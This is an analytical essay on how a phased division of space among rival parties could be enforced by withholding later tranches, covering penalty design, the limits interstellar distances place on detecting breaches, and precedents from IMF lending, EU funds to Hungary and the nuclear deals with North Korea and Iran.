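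Intelsat's history suggests that parties can begin before they agree on everything, provided the early terms stay in force while they negotiate. A custodian could release the first tranche under interim rules in the same way. But the United States accepted Intelsat's interim terms when it expected to lose influence anyway. Forethought notes that a country whose lead was growing might be less willing to accept such terms. That country would have reason to leave the shares of space open, while its rivals would have reason to insist on fixing them.

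Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a tentative draft treaty modelled on Intelsat. The draft calls for definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. It provides no fallback if the members miss this deadline.

A division of space would need a fallback for every release, in case the parties could not agree on whether someone had complied. Suppose a fifth of these decisions end in deadlock, whether or not the party has committed a breach. Releasing the tranche by default gives a violator an extra chance of escaping punishment, while withholding it gives a faithful party an extra chance of losing its reward. Either rule cuts the difference in value between compliance and breach by a fifth, so the limit on G falls from q(V − W) to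 0.8q(V − W).

The accused party benefits from stalling the vote if the fallback is for the custodian to release the tranche, and its rivals benefit if the fallback is to withhold it. A voting threshold that falls after a set period, like Intelsat's, would make stalling less useful to either side.

### When everyone would rather forgive a breach

Even after a clear finding of guilt, the parties may prefer not to carry out the penalty. Suppose the custodian is about to withhold a tranche worth 30 units to a violator. Guarding it would leave the others 5 units worse off, and the violator offers them 8 to release it. Accepting would make them 13 units better off and the violator 22. A party that expects such a deal thinks it will lose only 8 units if caught. If the others catch half of all violators, that party will cheat for any gain above 4 units, rather than only for gains above 15.

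A penalty is renegotiation-proof if, when the time comes to impose it, the parties cannot find an alternative they all prefer. Official lenders' penalties often fail this test, and the lenders waive their own conditions.

*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) examines the same weakness in business. A firm with few competitors may take on debt to commit itself to aggressive production. The commitment can disappear if the firm and its lender later agree to cancel the debt. The paper shows that this may happen when both sides have the same information, but generally not when their information differs. It also proposes debt contracts under which at least part of the debt survives renegotiation.

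The parties to a division of space probably could not rely on such ignorance. If they watched one another closely enough to catch breaches, they would also know a good deal about what each stood to gain from a settlement.

The parties could make it harder for a violator to negotiate away a penalty by requiring every compliant party to agree to a waiver, so that a single refusal would keep the penalty in place. They could also build the penalty into the guards so that nobody could lift it, but then nobody could correct a mistaken verdict.

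Another remedy is to make the violator give a victim something valuable. Everyone can gain from ending a penalty that merely leaves a tranche unused. But if the violator must give the victim 25 units before receiving its 30-unit tranche, the victim would lose by cancelling the transfer. The tranche still gets used, and the violator's net gain is only 5 units.

### How much to forfeit

The simplest rule takes away all of a violator's future tranches after any breach. A proportionate rule takes an amount that depends on how much the violator gained. The table shows a party's expected loss, assuming that its future tranches are worth 100 units, that it could seize nothing from the remainder, and that the others catch half of all breaches.

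| What a violator forfeits | Breach worth 4 | Breach worth 30 | Breach worth 30, after punishment for the smaller one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future tranches | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| As much as it gained | 2 | 15 | 15 |
| Three times what it gained | 6 | 45 | 44 |

Full forfeiture deters both breaches at first, but a party that has already lost everything for a small breach has no reason to refrain from a large one. Taking only what the party gained deters a breach only if detection is certain. To deter a breach, the forfeiture has to be at least 1/q times the gain, where q is the chance of detection, or twice the gain in this example. Taking three times the gain deters both breaches and leaves the party with a reason to comply after its first punishment.

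No rule can take more than the party is due, so under all three the party would still gain from a breach worth more than 50 units.

Proportionate forfeiture also reduces the harm done by a mistaken verdict, which may make the other parties more willing to convict. But judges would need to estimate the violator's gain. They might be able to do this for stolen territory, but a government that tortures prisoners gains nothing measurable in stars. The drafters would have to set a scale for such offences in advance. They could reserve full forfeiture for breaches that threaten the scheme itself, such as raiding the remainder or disabling its guards.

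### Who receives a forfeited share

If the other parties divide a violator's share, they can have a strong incentive to invent a breach. Suppose ten parties are each due 100 units, and three-quarters of the others can exclude any one of them. Seven parties acting together could exclude the other three one at a time and divide their shares. Each of the seven would then receive about 143 units instead of 100, even though no one had committed a breach.

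Forethought's draft treaty creates a mild form of this incentive. It reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries "in good standing", half of it divided in proportion to population. Excluding a country with a sixth of the world's people would increase every other country's portion of that half by a fifth, including for countries that voted for the exclusion. A two-thirds majority of vote share decides who is in good standing. The United States and the other founders would hold 67% of the equity that determines votes, just enough to exclude a country by themselves. The United States, with 52%, could also block any exclusion. Forethought's summary of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree.

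Even if the custodian leaves forfeited shares unallocated, the accusers may benefit from keeping a rival weak, or may later vote to divide the unallocated space. The terms could prevent that division by reserving the space for newcomers, or for the accused party if a later review clears them.

The custodian could also let a violator earn back part of its share through good conduct, so that the violator would still have something to lose. But this weakens the original threat. In the example with 100 units and a 50% chance of detection, letting a violator recover tranches worth 50 units today would lower the limit on G from 50 to 25.

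Leaving a forfeited share unallocated also makes renegotiation more tempting, since the violator wants the space and nobody else is using it. If other parties received the space, they would be reluctant to give it back, which would make the penalty more credible but would also reward them for false accusations. The drafters can reduce this conflict by separating the judges from the beneficiaries. For example, a victim could receive compensation for its proven losses but have no vote on the verdict, and the rest of the forfeited share could stay unallocated.

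### How wide the conditions should be

Some people fear that a settled division of space would give autocracies permanent power over vast populations, because the parties' promise to respect each other's territory would discourage anyone from intervening. This is a strong argument for making later tranches depend on respect for human rights. The other parties can refuse to release more territory to a dictator, but once they have released it, they may be unable to do anything about how the dictator governs it.

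But each extra condition creates another way to convict an innocent party. Suppose each condition carries a 1% chance of a mistaken guilty verdict at every release, and any guilty verdict means full forfeiture. A faithful party then has a 74% chance of receiving all ten tranches if there are three conditions, but only a 13% chance if there are twenty. A long list also lowers the party's confidence in the promise, which may weaken its incentive to keep any of the conditions.

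Vague conditions also give the judges more power. Forethought's draft treaty applies only two tests of good standing. A country must not have used more than a set amount of computing power to train AI systems without permission, and must not have taken aggressive action against members, such as a cyberattack. Inspectors might settle the first test by measuring computing power, but countries could still dispute what counts as aggression.

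A broad human-rights condition would leave a lot to the judge's interpretation. AI 2040 proposes a set of universal rights, and the critic of its epilogue suggests that forcing one's offspring to share one's aims could violate them. A rule against this would address the risk that a ruler fills a galaxy with loyal subjects. But every upbringing shapes a child's values to some extent, so a hostile judge could use the rule against almost any society.

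A human-rights condition can also weaken deterrence against war. Suppose a dictator would give up any amount of territory before loosening control at home. If all 100 units of the dictator's future tranches depend on respecting human rights, the dictator expects to lose them anyway, so has no reason to avoid an attack worth 30 units. If 70 units depend only on keeping the peace and 30 on respecting human rights, an attack with a 50% chance of detection would lose the dictator 35 units on average.

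Splitting the conditions this way keeps the incentive for peace, but only by giving a dictator 70 units of territory in which to go on abusing people. Anyone who considers that worse than a war would reject the compromise. The parties might protect at least some residents by making every tranche depend on a narrower condition, that residents be allowed to leave. This would be easier to check than the overall quality of a government, but it would help only people who had somewhere to go and knew they could leave. The terms would therefore also have to ensure that other parties admit them and that outsiders can tell them about the offer.

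## Detecting breaches across interstellar distances

Even well-written terms deter nobody unless the other parties learn of a breach and respond while they still have something to withhold. The examples so far used an assumed value for q, the chance that the other parties do this, often one half. The true value depends on how long news and orders take to travel and how clearly the evidence shows what happened.

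### How far away the threat still works

Light from Neptune reaches Earth in about four hours, and light from the nearest star beyond the Sun takes 4.2 years. News of a breach would take up to about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and 2.5 million years to arrive from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. The judges would then have to reach a verdict and order the guards of the next tranche to withhold it, and that order could also travel no faster than light.

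Suppose a violator is d light-years from the judges, the judges need j years to decide, and the violator's next tranche lies beside its existing territory. The order then takes effect 2d + j years after the breach. If releases are T years apart, a breach committed just after one release can stop the next only if

d ≤ (T − j)/2.

If releases are a century apart and an investigation takes ten years, the limit is 45 light-years. Roughly a thousand stars lie within that distance, out of at least a hundred billion in the Milky Way.

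A party within range can still time its breach to collect another tranche. If it is 30 light-years away, the order arrives 70 years after the breach, so a party that cheats 69 years before a release will still collect that tranche. Tranches delivered before the order arrives count towards W. On a schedule of ten tranches a century apart, the last comes after 900 years. A party 500 light-years away could cheat on the first day and receive all ten, since the order would arrive in year 1,010.

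An endless supply of tranches would help only with patient parties. If tranches keep coming at a steady rate, those due more than D years from now are worth V/(1 + r)^D today, where r is the party's discount rate. If the order takes D years to arrive, the compliance condition becomes

G ≤ qV/(1 + r)^D.

Suppose detection is certain, the judges decide at once, and V is ten times G. A party that discounts at 1% a year will then comply if it is within about 115 light-years of the judges. At 0.1% a year, the distance rises to about 1,150 light-years. A party in Andromeda would comply only if it discounted at less than about 0.00005% a year.

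Forethought illustrates this problem using a trade between Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in Andromeda. Earl agrees to use resources to make hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. Two million years later, Earl learns that Andy has not been running them. Earl can stop making hedonium, but Andy has already benefited from two million years of production. Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to learn of the breach.

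Suppose each side gives up 1 unit a year to make a contribution worth 2 units a year to the other. If Andy is honest, the net gain is 1 unit a year indefinitely. Cheating instead yields 2 units a year for two million years and nothing after that. Andy does better by cheating if a unit received in two million years is worth less than half a unit today, which is true at any annual discount rate above about 0.000035%.

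Earl at least controls the payments and can end them when he hears the news. If the penalty were instead to withhold a tranche near Andy, the order would take another 2.5 million years to arrive.

The news might also be uninformative. Forethought points out that a computer running hedonium probably looks much the same from space as one running copies of Earl, so Earl could watch Andromeda closely for millions of years without learning whether Andy was honest.

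Fast probes leave outsiders little time to respond. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light has covered half the distance to an observer by the time the observer first sees it. Guards 1,000 light-years from a launch would have 1,000 years' warning of a probe at that speed, but only ten years' warning of one at 99% of the speed of light. A civilisation could also stay hidden by postponing visible activity in each new galaxy until the light from it would reach outsiders too late for them to respond. A party that had secretly entered the remainder could similarly avoid visible activity until the custodian had released everything else.

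No warning is possible for the worst breaches. Forethought mentions the speculative danger that someone could trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy all particles inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light. News of the bubble would arrive at the same time as the bubble itself, so threatening to withhold a tranche afterwards would be useless.

Cosmic expansion limits punishment from Earth, however long the parties wait. The edge of the reachable universe is now 16.5 billion light-years away, and Ord notes that travellers who go more than halfway there can never return or send a signal home. Only about 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies are within that halfway point. Punishment requires three journeys, because the settlers travel out, the news comes back, and the order then goes out. Judges near the Sun could therefore punish new settlers only within a third of the full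 distance, or 5.5 billion light-years, a region that contains about 4% of the reachable galaxies.

### What longer intervals cost

Longer intervals between releases extend the judges' range, but the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach in the meantime. Ord estimates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year, or one part in 5 billion of the total. The table assumes that the judges are near the Sun and decide immediately.

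| Time between releases | Distance within which judges can stop the next tranche | Reachable galaxies lost per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 50 light-years | 0.000002% |
| 1,000 years | 500 light-years | 0.00002% |
| 200,000 years | 100,000 light-years (the width of the Milky Way) | 0.004% |
| 5 million years | 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 0.1% |
| 100 million years | 50 million light-years (the Virgo cluster) | 2% |

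These losses are enormous in absolute terms but proportionally small. Ord argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved a civilisation's chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. By the same reasoning, a 200,000-year wait would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of a lasting peace by more than one part in 25,000. Stars would burn fuel during the wait, but they radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. A civilisation that could extract energy from matter more efficiently, for instance by dropping it into black holes, would therefore lose little of the energy available to it.

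The parties' impatience limits the time between tranches much more than cosmic expansion does. To a party that discounts at 0.1% a year, waiting a century makes a tranche worth almost 10% less, while expansion puts only one galaxy in 50 million out of reach in that time. Intervals of 200,000 years would bring the whole Milky Way within the judges' range, but the tranches would be worth practically nothing to such a party.

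Expansion matters more for the last two releases in the 10% timetable. The first eight portions would be released within 100 million years, when only 2% of the galaxies now reachable would be out of reach. But about 20% would be out of reach by the ninth release, after a billion years, and about 80% by the tenth, after ten billion.

The outermost galaxies become unreachable first, so the custodian could avoid most of this loss by releasing them first and keeping the nearest until last. The early recipients would have to set out promptly, and judges near the Sun could not supervise them because news could never return from those galaxies.

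The critic's shells of 1,000 light-years begin with the nearest space, which makes early supervision easier but slows expansion. If, before each new shell opens, judges near the Sun must hear how the parties behaved at the edge of the last one and send an order back, the wait would be 2,000 years after the first shell, 4,000 after the second, and so on. Settlers would need about ten million years to gain access to everything within 100,000 light-years, and about six billion to get as far as Andromeda is now. By then, between 20% and 80% of the galaxies reachable today would be out of reach.

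Opening shells at a fixed interval can be just as wasteful. If each shell is 1,000 light-years thick when it opens, opening one every 10,000 years limits expansion to a tenth of the speed of light. Ord shows that a civilisation expanding steadily at that speed gets only a tenth as far as light, and so reaches only a thousandth as much matter. Opening a shell every 1,000 years would let settlers travel at nearly the speed of light without stopping, but the judges would have no time to check anything beyond the first few hundred light-years.

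The tenfold steps within the solar system avoid both problems. Eight steps a decade apart would mean losing about 240 galaxies, and news of a breach would arrive within hours.

All these losses follow from the assumption that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. According to Ord, measurements fit this assumption to within about 10%. But the limits may not apply if the expansion stops accelerating.

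### When the evidence is unclear

The gradual disarmament that Lockwood and Thomas describe requires each party to see exactly what the other has done. Guéron (2015), in *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, studies what happens when they cannot. In the model, two players choose how much to contribute to a joint project in each of infinitely many rounds, and they can never lower their contributions. In any single round, each player does best by contributing nothing, although both would gain if both contributed.

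Guéron then adds a smooth error to what the players observe, so that a slightly smaller contribution makes a suspicious reading only slightly more likely. Cooperation becomes impossible however small the error is, and neither player ever contributes anything.

A rough argument suggests why. With perfect observation, even a tiny shortfall ends cooperation, and the player loses all future gains. If observation has a smooth error, a tiny shortfall makes the other player only slightly more likely to stop. The expected penalty for holding back one more unit is that small increase in probability multiplied by the future gains. As contributions approach their limit, the future gains shrink towards zero, and eventually the expected penalty is less than what the player saves by holding back the unit. Nobody contributes after that point, so there is a last step, and cooperation unravels backward from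 it.

A designer can try to avoid the conditions that produce this result. One is that the players' only reward is each other's later contributions. A custodian can instead hold back a large tranche until the end, so that the future gains never shrink to nothing. Another is that the players can adjust their contributions by any amount. If the parties instead have to give up whole launchers, which inspectors can count, nobody can fall short by a tiny fraction.

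The kind of error also matters. If inspectors see everything when they visit but make only a random half of their planned visits, the error is not smooth, because even the smallest breach has a 50% chance of detection. Occasional thorough inspections may therefore deter small breaches better than continuous but slightly blurred observation from far away.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games*, tested both features of the model with people. Pairs of participants played a repeated game in which they contributed to a public good, and the researchers examined the effects of making contributions irreversible and monitoring imperfect. Both changes led to inefficient and unequal outcomes. Irreversibility lowered early contributions and made any initial gap between the two players last. Imperfect monitoring made it harder for players to cooperate on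 condition that the other did, and persistently reduced the group's contributions.

Lee and colleagues found that contributions fell, whereas Guéron's theory predicts no contributions at all. They can account for the results with a statistical model that includes conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Such people may keep some cooperation going where purely self-interested players would give up. But the lasting gap suggests that, in an exchange of permanent concessions, a party that starts cautiously could leave its partner at a long-term disadvantage. Requiring equal first concessions would reduce that risk.

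Unclear evidence also leads judges to punish parties that have done nothing wrong. Let f be the chance that they penalise a party that has complied. Compliance is then worth (1 − f)V + fW instead of V, and the compliance condition becomes

G ≤ (q − f)(V − W).

If the judges catch 50% of violators but also condemn 20% of faithful parties, the deterrent is only as strong as if they caught 30% of violators and condemned no faithful parties.

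Inspectors can make fewer mistakes by ignoring small discrepancies, but parties can exploit this. Suppose the terms allow each party 100 units of launch energy between releases. The inspectors' readings have a standard error of 5 units, and they penalise a party if its reading exceeds the limit by more than a set tolerance. A party loses 40 units of value if penalised and gains 1 for each unit of energy it uses above the limit, which it can exceed by at most 15 units. In the table, a faithful party uses exactly 100 units, and a self-interested one uses the amount that maximises its expected value.

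| Tolerance | Chance of penalising a faithful party at each check | Chance that a faithful party passes nine checks | Energy a self-interested party uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% | 92.4 |
| 5 | 16% | 21% | 97.4 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 81% | 102.4 |
| 15 | 0.1% | 99% | 107.4 |

With no tolerance, a self-interested party gives up part of its allowance to avoid a false alarm. With a tolerance of 15 units, honest parties are nearly safe from false alarms, but a self-interested party exceeds the limit by 7.4 units every time. The judges would seldom penalise it, and even when they did, they could not tell it from an honest party that had been unlucky.

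A tolerance of 7.6 units would give a self-interested party a reason to use exactly 100. But the judges would penalise a faithful party at about 6% of checks, giving it a 45% chance of at least one false penalty over nine checks. Averaging the readings of four independent meters would halve the error, so the designer could lower the tolerance to 4.8 units and still reduce false penalties to about 3% of checks.

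Inspectors with only one meter need more time to collect the extra readings. If releases are a century apart, spending 40 years on an investigation instead of 10 would cut the judges' range from 45 light-years to 30.

### Bringing the judges closer

Inspectors who lived among the settlers could see what happened inside a colony. If they could also withhold the next local tranche, they could respond to a breach without sending messages across interstellar distances. Present law would not place inspectors in the colonies. Haqq-Misra observes that the Outer Space Treaty's inspection clause refers to visits, not remote monitoring, and that states may find it infeasible to send anyone to inspect another state's interstellar equipment. The treaty also requires states to report on their space activities only as far as is feasible and practical, which may let them withhold information for security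 reasons. The terms of the division would therefore have to put inspectors aboard before departure.

The number of inspection posts needed depends on the release interval. With a century between releases, each post could cover a radius of 50 light-years, so the Milky Way's disc would need at least 15 million posts if it is 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 light-years thick. With a millennium between releases, each post could cover a radius of 500 light-years, and about 15,000 posts might be enough.

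Each post would need the power to enforce its decisions, perhaps through a nightwatchman, with all the surveillance that involves. A distant court could do little about a post that made mistakes or took bribes. An appeal from 500 light-years away would take at least 1,000 years, so a wrongly accused party could miss a tranche before the court corrected the error. The designer could make the posts more consistent by fixing the inspectors' rules and values before departure, but the rules might become badly outdated.

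A local post works only if the party's next tranche is also local, because the order still has a long way to travel if the tranche is in another part of the galaxy. Placing each new tranche beside the recipient's existing territory would let one post watch both, but it would also make the tranche easier for the recipient to raid.

Releasing near regions first would let the parties test their inspectors and meters while mistakes were still quick to correct. To avoid the slow spread of the 1,000-light-year shells, the custodian could limit settlers to nearby stars for a trial period and then open much larger regions. A 10,000-year trial would mean losing about 30,000 galaxies, or one in 500,000. But nearby stars are the hardest to protect by pursuit, so the custodian would need guards there from the start.

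The parties can avoid interstellar delays by finishing what they can before their probes leave, such as dismantling launchers, inspecting one another's probes and agreeing on rules. Forethought suggests delaying departures until people have reflected on the rules, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits, so that they know what dangers to guard against. A thousand years of preparation would put about 3,000 galaxies out of reach, and a million years about 0.02% of the total.

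A long delay would be harder on impatient parties and would give everyone more time to prepare a secret launch. An inspection before departure also cannot establish how settlers will treat their neighbours or their own residents after they arrive. To enforce those obligations with withheld tranches, the parties would still need inspectors at the destination.

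## How conditional release has worked on Earth

Lenders, governments and investors often hold money back until a recipient has kept its earlier promises. Their experience shows how recipients respond to the threat of losing later payments, but it is little help in working out how to guard what is withheld. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Union and venture capitalists control the money they have not yet paid out, and courts and states protect it for them. A borrower that misses its targets cannot seize the next installment of an IMF loan, whereas a party to a division of space might be able to seize the part that was withheld.

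### IMF loans

The IMF lends to countries that are struggling to pay for imports or service their foreign debts. It usually pays in instalments over one to four years and reviews the borrower's conduct before each one. Conditions can be numerical, such as a ceiling on central bank lending, or structural, such as passing a law or reforming a state company. The IMF can demand the most urgent steps as "prior actions", which the borrower must complete before it receives the money.

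Sri Lanka went through one of these reviews in May 2026. According to Hiru News, the country had met all its numerical targets for the end of 2025 and had restored electricity and fuel prices that cover costs, a prior action. It had also met most of the 22 structural benchmarks then due, some of them late. The IMF released about $695 million, bringing the total to about $2.4 billion of a roughly $3 billion programme. That left only about a fifth of the loan to reward further compliance.

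The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) covers 133 programmes that were running between September 2011 and the end of 2017. Borrowers met about 90% of the numerical conditions and about 80% of the structural ones, counting those completed late. Both figures overstate compliance because the IMF's database leaves out reviews that were never finished, so the conditions a government was about to miss when its programme collapsed are not counted. The review also found that more programmes were going off track than in the previous decade, some of them soon after they began. The next review will cover 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024, according to a presentation on the IMF's *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025).

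In an earlier count of 305 IMF programmes from 1979 to 1993, the economist Tony Killick found that borrowers left at least a fifth of the loan undrawn in 53% of them. Some of these countries had probably recovered and no longer needed the money, so leaving part of a loan undrawn doesn't always mean the borrower broke a promise. The IMF's board can also waive a condition that a borrower has missed, so a borrower can draw the whole loan without keeping every promise.

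The 2018 review counts waived conditions as unmet, so waivers covered at most about a tenth of the numerical conditions it assessed. Waivers could still have been a routine part of reviews, because if a review tests six conditions and the borrower has an independent 10% chance of missing each, it will miss at least one in 47% of reviews. Some leniency is reasonable, since a government can miss a target through bad luck. On average, growth in the first year or so fell more than one percentage point short of the IMF's forecasts, and a recession can push a government past its borrowing limit even if it has done everything it promised.

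*What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?* (Mourmouras, Ivanova and colleagues, 2003) concluded that whether a government carries out its programme depends mostly on its domestic politics. The study measured interruptions, compliance with conditions and the share of each loan that the IMF paid out. Powerful special interests, political instability, divided governments and inefficient bureaucracies all made implementation less likely. The number and type of conditions and the amount of effort the IMF put in made no material difference.

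This finding does not prove that withholding money is useless. Every programme in such a study is conditional, so the study compares different sets of conditions, not conditional loans with unconditional ones. The IMF may also impose more conditions on governments it trusts less, which would hide any benefit the conditions had. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect a longer list of conditions to make up for a government that cannot or will not act on them.

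The threat may be weak because the IMF keeps lending. Two-thirds of the countries eligible for its cheapest loans had at least one programme between 2010 and 2017, and about half of those countries spent at least six of the eight years in one. A government that loses a tranche can reasonably expect another programme before long, so its W is close to V even though it cannot seize the IMF's money. But V can be much larger than the tranche, because other official lenders often wait for the IMF's approval. In programmes for poorer countries, these lenders typically provide more than the IMF does.

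The IMF may also be more willing to pay some borrowers than others. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* finds that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with less stringent conditions. The 2018 review, however, reports that most of those consulted considered the IMF even-handed, although some objected to its decisions about conditions and loan sizes. If the Boston University finding is right, a borrower aligned with those shareholders has a lower q than its published terms suggest.

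### EU funds and Hungary

The European Union withheld money from Hungary for more than three years because Viktor Orbán's government had weakened the courts and failed to control corruption. Before the April 2026 election, the EU was blocking about €18 billion, or between 8% and 9% of Hungary's annual economic output. The money came from several funds with different conditions.

| Money | Main condition | What happened |
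|---|---|---|
| €10.2 billion for regional development | More independent courts | Released in December 2023 |
| €6.3 billion for regional development | Measures against corruption | €4.2 billion released in October 2026; the rest lapsed |
| €10.4 billion for recovery from the pandemic | 27 key reforms before any regular payment | First request, for €10 billion, made in September 2026 |
| €2.2 billion for regional development | Academic freedom | Still withheld when the EU and Hungary made a deal in May 2026 |

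The EU was slow to start withholding money over breaches of the rule of law. A regulation allowing this took effect in January 2021, but the member states did not use it against Hungary until December 2022. The European Parliament criticised the delay. The European Commission (2026), the EU's executive, replied that it had been gathering evidence while the EU's top court decided whether the regulation was valid.

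Orbán's government made some concessions in 2023 by passing judicial reforms, and the Commission responded by releasing the first €10.2 billion, as Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) reported. The announcement came a day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection, but the Parliament took it to court over the decision.

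In February 2026 an Advocate General of the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose advice does not bind the court, proposed annulling the release. According to *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), the Commission may not pay until the required reforms are in force and the country is applying them, and it must show that each condition has been satisfied. A recipient that is paid for passing a law has less reason to apply it. But finding out whether judges have become more independent takes much longer than checking that a law has passed.

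To address the EU's concerns about corruption, Orbán's government submitted a law in December 2024 on conflicts of interest in the trusts that run many Hungarian universities. The Commission found the law insufficient and kept the money frozen (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches of the principles*). Meanwhile, Hungary permanently lost about €2.1 billion because EU budget rules cancel regional funding that a country has not used within a set period. Even after this loss, the government did not meet the conditions.

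Progress came after a change of government. Wahl's *Hungary* (2026) reports that Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament on 12 April 2026. By the end of May, the Commission had offered to release €10 billion of recovery money and €6.4 billion of regional funding in exchange for reforms. Hungary joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, and Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports that the government amended more than 100 pieces of legislation. The member states released €4.2 billion of the regional funding on 13 October. According to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms* (2026), the other €2.2 billion depended on further steps, including phasing out the university trusts.

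The recovery money moved even faster. As of July, the Orbán-era dispute had kept Hungary from earning any payment under a plan approved in 2022 (Bonini, 2026). Hungary had until the end of August to complete the work and until 30 September to request payment, and it applied on the last day. On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of 127 milestones and targets (Gaál, 2026, *EU Commission Gives Preliminary Green Light to Hungary’s EUR 10 bln Recovery*). A committee of officials from the member states had four weeks to give its opinion, after which the Commission could approve payment for everything Hungary had completed.

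The outstanding item is a report on the effectiveness of tax rules. If it stays incomplete, the Commission will reduce the payment in proportion. If all 127 milestones had equal weight, each would be worth about €79 million, but the Commission can weight them differently. The plan combined the two kinds of forfeiture that the drafters of a division would have to choose between. Missing any of the 27 key reforms blocked every regular payment, while missing a minor milestone only reduces one payment.

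Orbán's resistance is easier to understand if we measure G and V for Hungary's leaders rather than for the country. Independent prosecutors and open public contracts could have lost the government its allies and perhaps its hold on power, while most of the €18 billion would have gone to regions, companies and public services. The sum was very large for Hungary, but its leaders may have had more to lose than to gain by meeting the conditions.

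The frozen money may still have worked indirectly. Magyar promised during the campaign to get it released, and some voters may have chosen Tisza partly for that reason. But Hungarians were also unhappy about corruption and a stagnant economy, so we can't tell from one election how much the money mattered. The rapid reforms afterwards are weak evidence of deterrence too, because the new government wanted many of them anyway. The deadlines probably affected how quickly it made reforms more than which ones it made.

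Some scholars feared that the EU would now pay too readily. Wahl cites an article by the law professors John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, who argue that the Commission unfroze Poland's funds too quickly after a pro-democratic coalition won the 2023 election. A friendly government can lose the next election before its reforms have taken hold. The €10 billion is the only payment Hungary will get from the recovery fund, so once it has been paid, the EU will have to rely on other parts of its budget to discourage a later government from undoing the reforms.

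### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon and let international inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors, to be finished by a target date of 2003. An international consortium would build the reactors, mostly with South Korean and Japanese money, at a cost of about $4.6 billion.

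The two sides were to move in matched steps. Before the consortium delivered the key nuclear components, North Korea had to let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had already made. It had to finish dismantling its old reactors by the time the new ones were complete. Most of the reward was therefore due late, as in the four-step exchange with a large final tranche.

The freeze lasted eight years, but the rewards fell far behind schedule. Congress was reluctant to fund the oil, which often arrived late, and the United States did not substantially ease its trade sanctions until 2000. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Some American officials reportedly expected the North Korean government to collapse before the consortium had to finish them.

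North Korea had secretly begun to acquire equipment for enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. This violated a 1992 declaration with South Korea that the Agreed Framework had committed it to implement. American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 and said their counterparts had admitted to the programme, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments from December. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

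The first serious breach was probably North Korea's enrichment programme, although the United States had already missed several of its own commitments. The American-led consortium was the first to openly stop meeting its obligations, when it cut off the oil. Either side could therefore excuse its own breaches by choosing to count one of the other's as the first.

Inspectors lived near the plutonium plant and would have noticed a restart almost immediately, so q was close to 1 there. It was much lower for enrichment, which a country can do in ordinary-looking buildings. North Korea kept its promise about plutonium but broke the one about enrichment. This fits the compliance condition, though it does not prove that the threat of losing the reactors caused the difference. North Korea may have only wanted to keep one route to a bomb open while it collected the oil.

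The freeze was also easy to undo. About 8,000 spent fuel rods, with enough plutonium for several bombs, stayed in North Korea in sealed canisters. Once the agreement collapsed, North Korea could extract the plutonium within months, whereas the unfinished reactors were useless to it. It therefore had a good alternative to the agreement throughout, and after years of delay it had little reason to believe the reactors would arrive.

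### The Iran agreement

The agreement Iran reached in July 2015 put more of the concessions first. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The United States, the EU and the United Nations lifted their main nuclear sanctions only after inspectors had confirmed these steps in January 2016. Iran could then sell its oil more freely and use tens of billions of dollars that had been frozen abroad.

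From that point, Iran's incentive to comply was keeping the relief. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the main limits, apart from two small and temporary excesses of heavy water. In this respect the agreement worked as intended for more than two years, during which Iran had a great deal to lose and inspectors had unusually good access to its declared sites.

The United States stopped carrying out its side of the agreement with Iran in May 2018. President Trump, who had not negotiated it, objected that some limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or support for armed groups. The United States restored its sanctions in two stages that year. European governments wanted to continue, but their companies feared American penalties and largely stayed away from Iran.

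Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in steps. In July 2019 it passed the ceiling on its uranium stockpile, and a week later the ceiling on enrichment. It took further steps about every two months, offering to reverse each one if it received the promised economic benefits. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, not far below weapons grade. This approach closely resembled Schwarz and Sonin's divided threat, but it failed to restore the benefits.

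The compliance condition explains why each side behaved as it did. For Iran, V was high until the United States left and much lower afterwards. For the Trump administration, V was the value of Iran's continued restraint. The administration discounted this value heavily because it expected some of the limits to expire, and it also expected renewed sanctions to win better terms. A designer who had checked only Iran's incentives would have missed the United States' reasons for ending the bargain.

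The agreement with Iran was designed so that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. Any participant could complain of a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so neither Russia nor China could protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month.

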